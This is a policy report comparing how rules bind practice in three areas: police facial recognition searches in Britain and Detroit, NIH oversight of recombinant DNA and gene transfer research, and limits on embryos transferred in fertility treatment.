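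A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the unknown person in the photograph, so it matters whose pictures police keep. Wilding and Milmo's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that the British custody images include large numbers of people whom police never charged. Police have also searched passport photographs. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that officials decided this was "not high risk" and did not ask the Information Commissioner for advice.

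The operator's judgment that two faces look alike adds little to the software's similarity score, because the software has already picked out the faces that look most like the suspect. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records or DNA, is better confirmation.

### What the police gain

*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, describes a woman who reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched security footage of the man to a 14-year-old custody photograph and arrested him within 48 hours. He is now serving a life sentence. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, police used a search to identify a man who had attacked a bus driver with a knife, and a court sentenced him to five years. According to the guide, finding a suspect takes an average of two weeks or more by traditional methods, but a few hours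 or sometimes minutes with facial recognition. Police also use the technology to identify missing people and the dead.

The government chose these examples, and the guide gives no figure for how many searches end in a conviction. But the bus case is hard to dismiss, because without a name detectives would have had little reason to look at a photograph that old. In polling, the public has also rated retrospective search the most acceptable kind of police facial recognition.

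### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

American policing is local, and thousands of departments have decided for themselves whether to run facial recognition searches and what rules to write, if any. In Detroit, a search led to the arrest of the wrong man. After a camera recorded a theft at a Shinola watch store in 2018, facial recognition software flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match for the thief in the grainy video. Two years after the theft, police arrested Williams on his front lawn in the suburb of Farmington Hills, in front of his wife and two young daughters, Fox News reported.

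Williams sued in 2021, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate who approved the warrant by leaving facts out of the application. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented him, reports on its page *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search and had not trained officers in its dangers. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describes a lawsuit by another man whom Detroit police had falsely arrested in similar circumstances.

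The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and agreed to enforce a revised directive on facial recognition. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the full terms.

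Detroit officers may now search a face only in investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. A shoplifting case like the one that led police to Williams would no longer qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and the lead report must accompany any request for a warrant. Examiners must record flaws in the probe image, any editing, and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. That number could help a magistrate a good deal, because a match is less convincing if the database has five pictures of a man and the software picked out only one. These rules make it harder for a detective to leave out the weak points, as Williams said the detective in his case had done.

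Under the strictest rule, officers cannot arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match plus a witness who picks the same person from a lineup. They need further independent, reliable evidence. The rule makes sense because the software returns faces that resemble the offender's, so an honest witness may well pick the same wrong person. For the same reason, the department cannot hold a lineup based on a match alone.

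The settlement is unusual in how it is enforced. Any breach of the directive counts as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. The federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years, during which the department may not propose changes that weaken the new protections. The department also had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a match, and tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence.

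Unlike an ordinary police policy, the Detroit agreement can be enforced by a court, but it binds only one department. Only the parties can ask the court to enforce it, so the next person whom Detroit police wrongly arrest would probably have to bring a new case. The court's power to enforce the agreement lapses in June 2028, and the department can then ask the city's Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules. Some states have passed laws with no such expiry date. Maine banned most police use of facial recognition in 2021, with exceptions for serious crimes, and in 2024 Maryland barred officers from relying on a match alone to establish probable cause.

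The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the new policies the best in the nation for departments that insist on using the technology, but describes police use of it in any form as "deeply problematic". *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. Better rules of evidence would not answer that objection, because they protect people only from false matches. The Detroit directive partly addresses it by barring officers from using facial recognition to watch the public or check immigration status, or to search for people solely because of their politics or religion.

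### The Police National Database and its threshold

British police forces shared one national system, whereas the United States had thousands of local ones, so a single decision about the match threshold affected every British force. The Home Office added face search to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded the software in 2021. Its own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men. Results also varied by race. In late 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software independently.

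The laboratory found large differences between groups. The table shows how often a search returned a wrong face when the person in the probe image was not in the database.

| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
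| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

The most quoted comparison, that Black women had nearly 100 times the false match rate of white women, is true at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but seven in ten searches for Black women return a wrong face, far more than at 0.80. A ratio between groups is therefore a poor guide to which setting does the most harm. At 0.90 the testers found no false matches, but the system missed more of the people it should have found, and it missed Black people most often. It returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

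These rates come from a test database with equal numbers of each group, which the national one is unlikely to have. The laboratory also calculated the results for probe images with the same mix of groups as the people police arrest. By its figures, Black women are about 1% of those arrested but would be 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first at 0.70. White men are 69% of those arrested and would be 29% of those wrongly ranked first.

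Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe what happened next, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The Home Office and the council have refused to say what threshold police now use.

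Nobody can tell from those percentages how many correct leads the forces lost. Suppose that the council chose 0.90 and that police photographs were as clear as the laboratory's. The right person would then appear in 92% of the searches where he was in the database, so a 14% return rate would mean that he was in it about 15% of the time. At the old setting, 56 of every 100 searches returned a face, and about 41 of those 56 would have returned only wrong ones. Police photographs are less clear than the laboratory's, and a blurred image of the right man can easily score below 0.90, so the true loss was probably larger. To measure it, the council would have needed to count how many of the lost leads had been correct. The complaints that Wilding and Boffey report were about the number of leads.

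The legal position is also uncertain. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police broke its equality duty because it had not done enough to check its software for bias. The chiefs had the results of such a check and went back to the more biased setting. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding rights and would be unlikely to survive in court. The police could reply that the law requires them only to have due regard to equality, and that officers check every match. A court would probably want evidence that those checks catch errors.

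The Home Office made the test results public on 4 December 2025 and said that the software was biased "in a limited set of circumstances". The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of them only about a week earlier. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO could not have objected to the lower threshold in 2024 because it did not know about the problem.

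The police responded by reissuing their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to look into the searches. But earlier in 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to require one before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported.

Its findings came out in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises them in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% (about 215,600) returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% in 2024, so forces were probably not using a strict threshold. In some cases officers relied on a match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

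By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is one of their better arguments, but the missing records weaken it, because an arrest on a bad match is hard to trace if nobody logged the search. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. National rules are also less extensive for these searches than for live cameras. The government's guide lists College of Policing guidance for live use only, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland had no specific policy on retrospective searches. In the Information Commissioner's audits, forces complied less well with data protection law on these searches than on live use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

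The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to begin trials in early 2026. The laboratory found that the new algorithm can run at settings with no statistically significant difference between groups. The database was running an old version of Cognitec's software, so newer software may remove much of the problem. Cognitec's error rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between a 2018 update and a 2024 version, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But someone will still have to choose a threshold for the new algorithm, and forces that want more leads will have the same reason to ask for a lower one. The planned British statute could set the threshold instead, if the government decides to include one.

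### Face searches by phone

Some forces now let officers run these searches in the street. An officer photographs someone who refuses to give a name, or who can't, and an app compares the picture with police databases. This can spare people a trip to the police station. In one case in the government's guide, it let officers take home a drunk man who couldn't speak. South Wales and Gwent police were early users, and Merseyside Police put the app on 125 officers' phones in one area in November 2025 (Wilding and Dathan, 2026, *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*). West Midlands Police has run searches on images from officers' body cameras, and its ethics committee has discussed drones. The Met had its own pilot by November 2026 (CaraComp, 2026, *AI Facial Recognition Bias*). The Home Office says it has no plans for a national rollout and that each force can decide for itself. Daragh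 Murray, a law academic who reviewed the Met's live cameras, objected that forces were adopting the apps before ministers had finished consulting on what the law should be. By contrast, Detroit's directive bans face searches on mobile devices.

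## Gene transfer research under the US National Institutes of Health guidelines

Police forces mostly began using facial recognition before they had detailed rules for it, whereas biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, in 1974 and resumed them only after agreeing on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of America's medical research, turned those precautions into guidelines in 1976. Congress never made them law, yet university laboratories have worked under them ever since. The laboratories have a good safety record, but in the 1990s researchers testing gene treatments on patients mostly ignored the duty to report harm to NIH.

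### From Asilomar to the guidelines

By the early 1970s researchers could put genes from viruses or animals into bacteria, and some worried that bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to lift the pause.

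The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene. Riskier work needed specially equipped rooms or strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments. They left aside most other questions, including whether anyone should alter human genes. Their motives were partly political, since they could see that legislators might otherwise shut down whole areas of research.

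NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in the same year to work out the details. Members of Congress introduced several bills on the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. In 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance requiring every laboratory in the city, including private ones, to follow the NIH guidelines.

### How the guidelines bound researchers

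NIH's power over researchers came from its grants. Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office in charge of the guidelines, told a Senate subcommittee that NIH could limit, suspend or withdraw its support from an institution that broke them. It could also require the institution to get advance approval for every recombinant DNA project. If a university takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA research, its privately funded scientists must follow the guidelines too. Colleagues could lose their grants over one researcher's breach, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

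Each institution has a biosafety committee that does most of the checking. It assesses laboratories, containment and staff training, and approves potentially hazardous work. RAC, whose members included scientists, ethicists and lawyers, advised NIH's director on the rules and discussed difficult cases in public.

A company that took no NIH money and worked alone was outside this system, although it could comply voluntarily. The gap mattered less in medicine, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates every clinical trial of a gene treatment under statute, whoever pays for it. An FDA official told RAC in 2000 that he knew of very few gene treatment trials at institutions without NIH funding for recombinant DNA research.

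No known epidemic or environmental disaster has come from recombinant DNA, but nobody can tell how much of this safety was due to the guidelines' precautions, because the risks turned out to be lower than scientists had feared. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) gives the lower risks as the reason for several major revisions to the guidelines between 1979 and 1983. These revisions are better evidence in favour of guidance than the safety record. If Congress had passed one of the 1977 bills, it might have had to amend the statute each time a precaution proved unnecessary.

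### Martin Cline's experiment

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two women, one in Israel and the other in Italy, for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed the cells to working copies of the gene they needed, and put the cells back. His university's review committee had not approved the experiment. The treatment doesn't seem to have helped or harmed either patient.

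NIH had no authority over hospitals in Jerusalem or Naples, but it funded much of Cline's research in the United States. It investigated and concluded that he had broken both the guidelines and the federal regulations on human subjects. Cline lost some of his grants and stepped down as head of his division. Because he had also broken regulations, the case does not isolate the effect of the guidelines. It does show that a funder can punish a researcher for work done in another country if the researcher still wants its funding.

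### A committee without a veto

During the 1980s a RAC subcommittee wrote a new chapter of the guidelines on gene transfer into patients, covering trial design and informed consent. At first, RAC reviewed each trial in public and NIH's director decided whether it could go ahead. By 1995 NIH had approved more than 100 trials, and many of the feared harms had not appeared. That year NIH stopped requiring full review of routine trials. In 1997 it stopped approving trials altogether, because the FDA was already approving them. RAC still discussed the most novel proposals, about a tenth of the total, but could only give advice.

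The advice still had some influence. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) records that RAC had planned to discuss nine trials that March, but researchers withdrew two after reading its comments, to do more laboratory or animal studies. A third proposal was to inject a gene into the brains of children with Canavan's disease, which usually kills within ten years. RAC found, by 13 votes to none with one abstention, that the researchers lacked the data to proceed, but it had no power to stop the trial. The parents of the first child treated with an earlier version told the committee that stopping the trial would be a death sentence.

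The timetable weakened RAC further. The FDA had to respond to a proposed trial within 30 days, but RAC met four times a year, so some researchers had already treated patients by the time RAC discussed whether their trials were a good idea.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a partial deficiency of a liver enzyme that clears ammonia from the body. Doctors used a disabled adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to deliver a working copy of the gene for the enzyme. He died in September 1999, and NIH presumed that his was the first death directly caused by gene transfer. RAC had approved the trial in 1995, when it still had the power to block it, so letting the committee keep that power would not necessarily have saved him.

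The investigators reported the death immediately. NIH then requested safety data from every registered researcher who had used adenoviruses in patients, covering more than 70 trials and over 1,200 people. The guidelines already required researchers to tell NIH at once about any serious adverse event, such as a death, a hospital admission or a lasting disability, whether or not the treatment had caused it.

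According to a letter from Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, the replies described 691 serious adverse events over about seven years. Researchers had previously reported 39 of them to NIH, a compliance rate of 5.6%. *Gene Therapy*, from Representative Waxman's office, lists his correspondence with NIH, including his request for copies of the other 652 reports. In March 2000 NIH raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

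The same researchers had a much better record of reporting to the FDA. Raub (2000), a senior health department official, told the Senate that a joint analysis by the two agencies had found adverse events in gene transfer trials "appropriately reported to the FDA" and on time. Researchers therefore complied with the regulation and ignored the guideline, often for the same event, which makes this comparison of hard and soft law unusually close to an experiment.

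The comparison is not quite fair to the guidelines, because the FDA required less reporting. It required a report within 15 days only if an event was serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment, and within seven days if such an event was fatal or life-threatening. Everything else could wait for an annual report. Legally binding rules did not make the Pennsylvania trial safe either. FDA inspectors found that the institute running it had not ensured that all participants were eligible and had not promptly reported some animal test results. According to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, FDA officials blamed staff shortages, which had led them to rely on written reports instead of inspections.

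Most of the unreported events were probably not caused by the treatment. Patterson said that they were largely due to the patients' underlying disease, to other drugs such as chemotherapy, or to known effects such as fever. The FDA mainly used the reports to decide whether a trial was safe to continue, and kept them confidential. But NIH was supposed to look for patterns across trials and tell researchers and the public, which it couldn't do with 94% of the reports missing. It is unknown whether complete reports would have revealed a danger in time to save Gelsinger.

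### Why researchers did not report

Some of the failure came from confusion. The FDA dealt with a trial's sponsor, often a company, while NIH dealt with the doctor leading the research, and the two agencies wanted different events reported on different timetables. According to NIH's minutes for June 2000, visits to universities confirmed that staff did not know what to report to whom, particularly in company-sponsored trials and trials at several sites.

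Companies had a reason to prefer the FDA, which by law had to keep trial information confidential, whereas anything sent to NIH could become public and reach competitors or investors. Some researchers and sponsors therefore marked their reports to NIH as confidential, which prevented RAC from discussing them. RAC had objected to this practice at a meeting about two weeks before Gelsinger died. Lurie (2000), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, argued in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study* that the real problem was the FDA's secrecy, because NIH would not have needed a second set of reports if the FDA had published what it knew.

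Academic researchers could have commercial interests too. James Wilson, who directed the Pennsylvania institute, had founded a company with rights to some of his research. At the Senate hearing, Gelsinger's father, Paul, accused the biotechnology industry of "putting money and fame ahead of patient safety". A financial stake is a good reason not to leave reporting to the researcher's conscience, though it does not prove that anyone hid a report.

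LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, gave the senators a simpler explanation, that researchers had stopped taking RAC seriously once it could no longer block a trial. Patterson answered that the duty to report had never depended on RAC's power of approval. She was right about the rule, but Walters was talking about how people behave, and many who spoke to NIH's working group on the affair agreed with him. His explanation is probably incomplete, though, because RAC kept its veto over novel trials until October 1997. If researchers had reported properly until then, at least 652 of the 691 events would have had to happen in the last two of the seven years, which seems unlikely.

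The penalty was probably also too severe to be believable, since few researchers would expect NIH to cut off a university's funding over a late form. In June 2000 NIH was still working with its lawyers on a set of graded sanctions. Meanwhile it wrote to researchers, telephoned them and visited institutions, and Raub stressed that the visits were "not investigations or audits".

### What changed

The FDA was able to act faster. It stopped the trial when it learned of the death, and in January 2000 it halted the institute's other trials. A letter from the FDA (2000) lists eight applications. The health department also asked Congress to let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a Washington children's hospital that had worked on the trial each paid the government a little over $500,000 to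 settle civil claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

NIH strengthened RAC without a new law. The NIH working group recommended that local biosafety committees withhold their approval until RAC had finished its review. Researchers already needed local approval, so this would stop them from treating patients before RAC had given its advice. NIH adopted the change later in 2000.

NIH mostly changed its reporting rule to fit what researchers were already doing. RAC stopped demanding immediate reports of every serious adverse event and settled for those related to the treatment (BioCentury, *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events*, 2000). NIH then proposed to match the FDA's definition and deadlines, and did so in 2001. Researchers were more likely to follow a single set of requirements, but they now decided which events were related to their own treatment before NIH heard about them.

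As the FDA gained experience, RAC's reviews added less. In 2014 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that RAC review individual trials only when they raised concerns that other regulators could not adequately assess. NIH ended RAC's review of individual trials in 2019 and left their oversight to the FDA and local committees.

### Heritable genome editing

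The trials RAC approved altered cells in a patient's body, and the changes were not meant to be inherited. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm can pass a change on to later generations. RAC's policy was not to consider proposals for such edits. Since late 2015 Congress has also barred the FDA from spending money to review them, which in effect bans the procedure in the United States.

By then a new editing tool, CRISPR, had made it much easier to alter embryos. In February 2017 the National Academies set out criteria for trials of heritable editing. Among other things, a trial would have to aim to prevent a serious disease, have no reasonable alternative and change a gene only to a version that is common and known to be harmless. Researchers would also need good safety data, independent oversight and plans to follow the children and their descendants.

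In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had cited the Academies' report in support of his plans, and in the same week he published his own ethical principles in a journal, which later retracted them. His experiment failed the Academies' criteria. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The edits also did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people from the virus.

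Perhaps no guidance would have stopped He Jiankui, since a Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and people who do that may well break statutes too. The criteria also had a weakness, because they described when editing might be acceptable and an ambitious scientist could present that as permission. Chinese guidance already prohibited what he did but carried no specific criminal penalty, so the court had to convict him of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then amended its criminal law, with effect from March 2021, to make implanting edited embryos an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

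Several American scientists had known something of He's plans, but none raised the alarm publicly. As with the missing NIH reports, they had no strong reason to pass on what they knew. They also had no obvious body to tell. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar and chaired the Hong Kong summit where He presented his work, called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential channel for reporting such experiments.

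Scientific societies have since moved from setting criteria for heritable editing towards a pause. In May 2025 two international societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year moratorium. That autumn Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, was pursuing the same goal. The call for a moratorium binds neither company. American law would stop them from running a trial at home, but they could look for a country with weaker rules, as Cline did. They would have no NIH money to lose, because Congress bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

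## Limits on embryos transferred in fertility treatment

No national law in the United States limits how many embryos a fertility doctor may place in a patient's womb. A professional body sets limits but cannot fine doctors who exceed them. Doctors came to follow the limits anyway, and by 2024 twins and triplets made up a smaller share of IVF births in the United States than in Britain, where a statutory regulator licenses every clinic. The change took about 25 years. Belgium more than halved its rate of multiple births in far less time by paying for treatment on condition that doctors transferred fewer embryos.

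### Why clinics transferred several embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect a patient's eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. Most embryos never become babies, so transferring several improves the odds of a birth, but it also makes twins and triplets more likely. According to *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019* (2022), by Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a twin is four times as likely as a single baby to die before birth, seven times as likely to die soon after birth and six times as likely to have cerebral palsy. Mothers of twins also face more complications, such as high blood pressure and haemorrhage.

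Transferring two embryos instead of one raises the chance of a birth but also the risk of twins. Suppose, as a simplification, that each embryo has a 10% chance of becoming a baby, whatever happens to the others. Transferring two gives a 19% chance of a birth, and about one birth in 19 is twins. If laboratories improve and the chance per embryo rises to 30%, transferring two gives a 51% chance of a birth, but 18% of those births are twins. The true risk is higher. Among British patients aged 35 and under who received two embryos, more than 30% of births were multiple. A number of embryos that was fairly safe in one decade could therefore be dangerous in the next.

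Transferring the same two embryos one after the other also gives a 51% chance (30%, plus 30% of the remaining 70%), with almost no risk of twins. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports in *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* that the two approaches produce similar numbers of births in practice. But the second embryo has to survive freezing, and the patient needs a second procedure.

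Many American patients pay for IVF themselves, which gives them a reason to want several embryos transferred at once. Some couples also hope for twins. A 1992 Act of Congress required clinics to report their results, and from 1997 the government published each clinic's success rate, so a clinic could look better than its competitors by transferring more embryos.

### The American limits

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) first issued limits in 1998 and revised them seven times between 2004 and 2021. It writes them with the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), to which most American clinics belong.

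The limits depend on the patient's age and prospects, and they have fallen most for younger women, who are most likely to have twins. In 2008 the normal maximum for a woman under 35 was two embryos. In 2013 it became one for a patient with good prospects if the embryo was a blastocyst, meaning it had grown in the laboratory for five or six days, which lets doctors choose better among embryos. ASRM's *Guidance on the limits to the number of embryos to transfer* (2021) advises a single embryo for patients under 38 with good prospects, and for anyone whose embryo has tested as having the normal number of chromosomes. Limits for older women have changed little. The ASRM limit in 2004 for most women over 40 was five embryos, and five is still the maximum for women of 41 or 42 with poorer prospects who receive embryos younger than blastocysts.

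Doctors may exceed the limits if they record their reasons. SART may audit a clinic whose multiple pregnancy rate is well above average, and can expel one that persistently ignores the guidance. An expelled clinic used to lose its membership and some of its reputation. In Tennessee it could now also lose its certification, because the state recently made SART membership a condition of certification for clinics.

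ASRM opposes strict legal caps because they prevent doctors from adapting treatment to the patient. The Belgian rule supports this objection. When a patient uses donated eggs, the risk of twins depends mainly on the age of the donor, who is usually younger than the patient. ASRM's limits accounted for this by 2004. The Belgian rule set its limits by the recipient's age, so doctors could legally transfer two or more embryos from a young donor's eggs to an older woman, and often did.

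### The octuplets

In July 2008 Michael Kamrava, a fertility doctor in Beverly Hills, transferred 12 embryos to Nadya Suleman, a 33-year-old who already had six children. The guidelines allowed two. Suleman gave birth to octuplets in January 2009, nine weeks early. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Octumom doctor could still be struck off*, Kamrava testified that he had been apprehensive but went along with his patient's informed wishes.

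ASRM's guidance had no legal force, but the Medical Board of California licenses the state's doctors and could discipline them. An administrative judge recommended five years of supervised probation, reasoning in part that Kamrava was unlikely to repeat his mistakes under such public scrutiny. The board overruled the judge in June 2011 and revoked Kamrava's licence. It found that he "did not exercise sound judgment" and should have transferred no more than two embryos, CBS News reported. The guidelines give the same number, so they seem to have served as evidence of what a competent doctor would do, much as they would in a negligence case.

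The board based its decision on Suleman and two other patients. Center for Genetics and Society's *Eight Babies and the End of a Doctor's Career* quotes its statement that "it is a three-patient case". One of the others, aged 48, had become pregnant with quadruplets after Kamrava transferred seven embryos to her. Revocation is uncommon in California, according to UPI's *'Octomom' doctor has license revoked* (2011), and this one came almost two and a half years after Suleman gave birth. A doctor who routinely transferred three embryos to young women would have broken the same guidance, but the board probably would not have disciplined them.

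### What happened to triplets

Kulkarni, Jamieson and colleagues (2013), in *Fertility Treatments and Multiple Births in the United States*, estimated that by 2011 fertility treatment accounted for more than a third of American twins and about three-quarters of triplets and larger sets. They based the natural rate on births in the early 1960s, before fertility treatments were available, and adjusted it for mothers' ages. From 1998 to 2011, the share of IVF procedures that transferred three or more embryos fell from 79% to 24%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Rates of multiple births and multiple embryo IVF procedures have decreased* (2013). The national rate of triplets and larger sets fell by only 29%.

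Part of the gap comes from treatments that embryo limits don't cover because no embryos are transferred. Some drugs make the ovaries release several eggs at once, and conception then happens inside the body. Brown University (2013), where one of the researchers worked, said that multiple births from non-IVF treatments "continue unabated".

The fall has since become much steeper. *Declines in Triplet and Higher-order Multiple Births in the United States, 1998–2023* (Martin and Osterman, CDC, 2024) puts the rate of such births at 193.5 per 100,000 births in 1998, 153.5 in 2009 and 73.8 in 2023. The decline was not statistically significant until 2009. Over the whole period, the rate fell by 71% among white mothers but rose by 25% among Black mothers, and the figures do not show why.

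IVF now accounts for few of the babies born in triplet or larger pregnancies in the United States. ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) reports that 0.04% of the 97,549 IVF births at SART clinics in 2024 were triplets, which is about 40 sets, or 120 babies. The country had 2,653 babies from triplet or larger pregnancies in 2023. Most of the rest must come from natural conception and from fertility treatments that the limits never covered.

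### Britain and Belgium

Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990 to license and inspect fertility clinics. In 2003 the authority stopped clinics from transferring three embryos to patients under 40, except in exceptional circumstances. That dealt with triplets but not twins, so in 2007 it began a campaign for single transfers, and in 2009 it set a maximum multiple birth rate for clinics, which it lowered in steps to 10%. Each clinic writes its own strategy for meeting the target, including which patients should receive one embryo. According to HFEA's *Our campaign to reduce multiple births*, inspectors warn clinics that are likely to miss the target.

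The national rate fell below 10% in 2017. In 2023, about one in ten clinics still missed the target, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2023* (2025).

From July 2003 the Belgian government paid the laboratory costs of up to six IVF cycles for women under 43, on condition that doctors limited the number of embryos transferred. Belgian fertility doctors had proposed this after calculating how much the state would save on care for premature babies, as one of them, Willem Ombelet, explained in Contemporary OB/GYN's *Reimbursement of IVF in Belgium if only one embryo is transferred*. A woman under 36 could receive only one embryo in her first cycle, usually one in her second and two after that. Women aged 36 to 39 could have two, or three from the third cycle, and there was no limit on fresh embryos for women aged 40 or over. The government can withhold payment for cycles that break the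 rules.

De Neubourg, Bogaerts and colleagues (2013), in *The history of Belgian assisted reproduction technology cycle registration and control*, found that multiple pregnancies fell from 27% to 11% between 2003 and 2010, with no drop in the pregnancy rate per cycle. Most of the improvement was immediate. Twins and triplets together made up 24% to 34% of deliveries in the years before Belgium limited the number of embryos transferred, but no more than about 13% from 2004.

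The table compares the three countries. The CDC counts each twin separately, so the American figures up to 2018 have been converted to count each set once. The Belgian figures are for pregnancies.

| Year | Britain | Belgium | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 28% | Not given | Not given |
| 2000 | Not given | Not given | 35% |
| 2003 | Not given | 27% | Not given |
| 2010 | Not given | 11% | Not given |
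| 2014 (Britain), 2015 (US) | 14.4% | Not given | 21% |
| 2017 | Under 10% | Not given | 15% |
| 2019 (Britain), 2018 (US) | 6% | Not given | 12% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | Not given | 2.6% |

The British figure for 2024, from HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), is preliminary, and the American one covers only the 364 clinics that report to SART, so the difference between them is too small to matter. More importantly, the United States was still at 12% in 2018, about where Belgium had been since 2004.

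### How much credit the guidance deserves

Micah Hill, then president of SART, told CNN's Jacqueline Howard in 2024 that the declines tended to follow updates to the guidelines. This is weak evidence, because the guidelines went through seven versions in 17 years, so almost any decline would follow an update. The CDC found only one turning point in the triplet rate, in 2009. The birth of the octuplets, a revision of the guidelines and better methods of freezing embryos all came at around that time.

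The 2013 revision is more persuasive evidence that guidance affects practice. Twin births after IVF had been falling slowly. But according to the CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* for 2015, the rate of elective single transfers, in which the patient has other embryos available, rose by 33% between 2013 and 2014 and by another 22% the next year. This was the first change of that size, and it came right after ASRM lowered the limit to one for many younger patients.

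Fertility treatments not covered by the limits provide a rough comparison. Multiple births from those treatments did not fall when triplet births from IVF did, so a general change in patients' attitudes to risk can't be the main explanation. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the guidance from that of improvements in IVF. In Britain, the average chance that a transferred embryo made from a patient's own eggs would lead to a birth rose from 20% in 2014 to 30% in 2024, which made a single transfer much easier to accept.

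Belgium is the best evidence that doctors did not have to wait for embryo freezing to improve before transferring fewer embryos. In 2004, 9.5% of cycles with frozen embryos led to a delivery, compared with 18.6% of fresh cycles using standard IVF, yet the multiple birth rate had already dropped. *Belgian legislation and the effect of elective single embryo transfer* (Gordts, Campo and colleagues, 2005) found that at one centre, single transfers rose from 14% to 49% after the rule and twin pregnancies fell from 19% to 3%, while the overall pregnancy rate went from 36% to 37%. American guidelines still allowed young women two embryos five years later.

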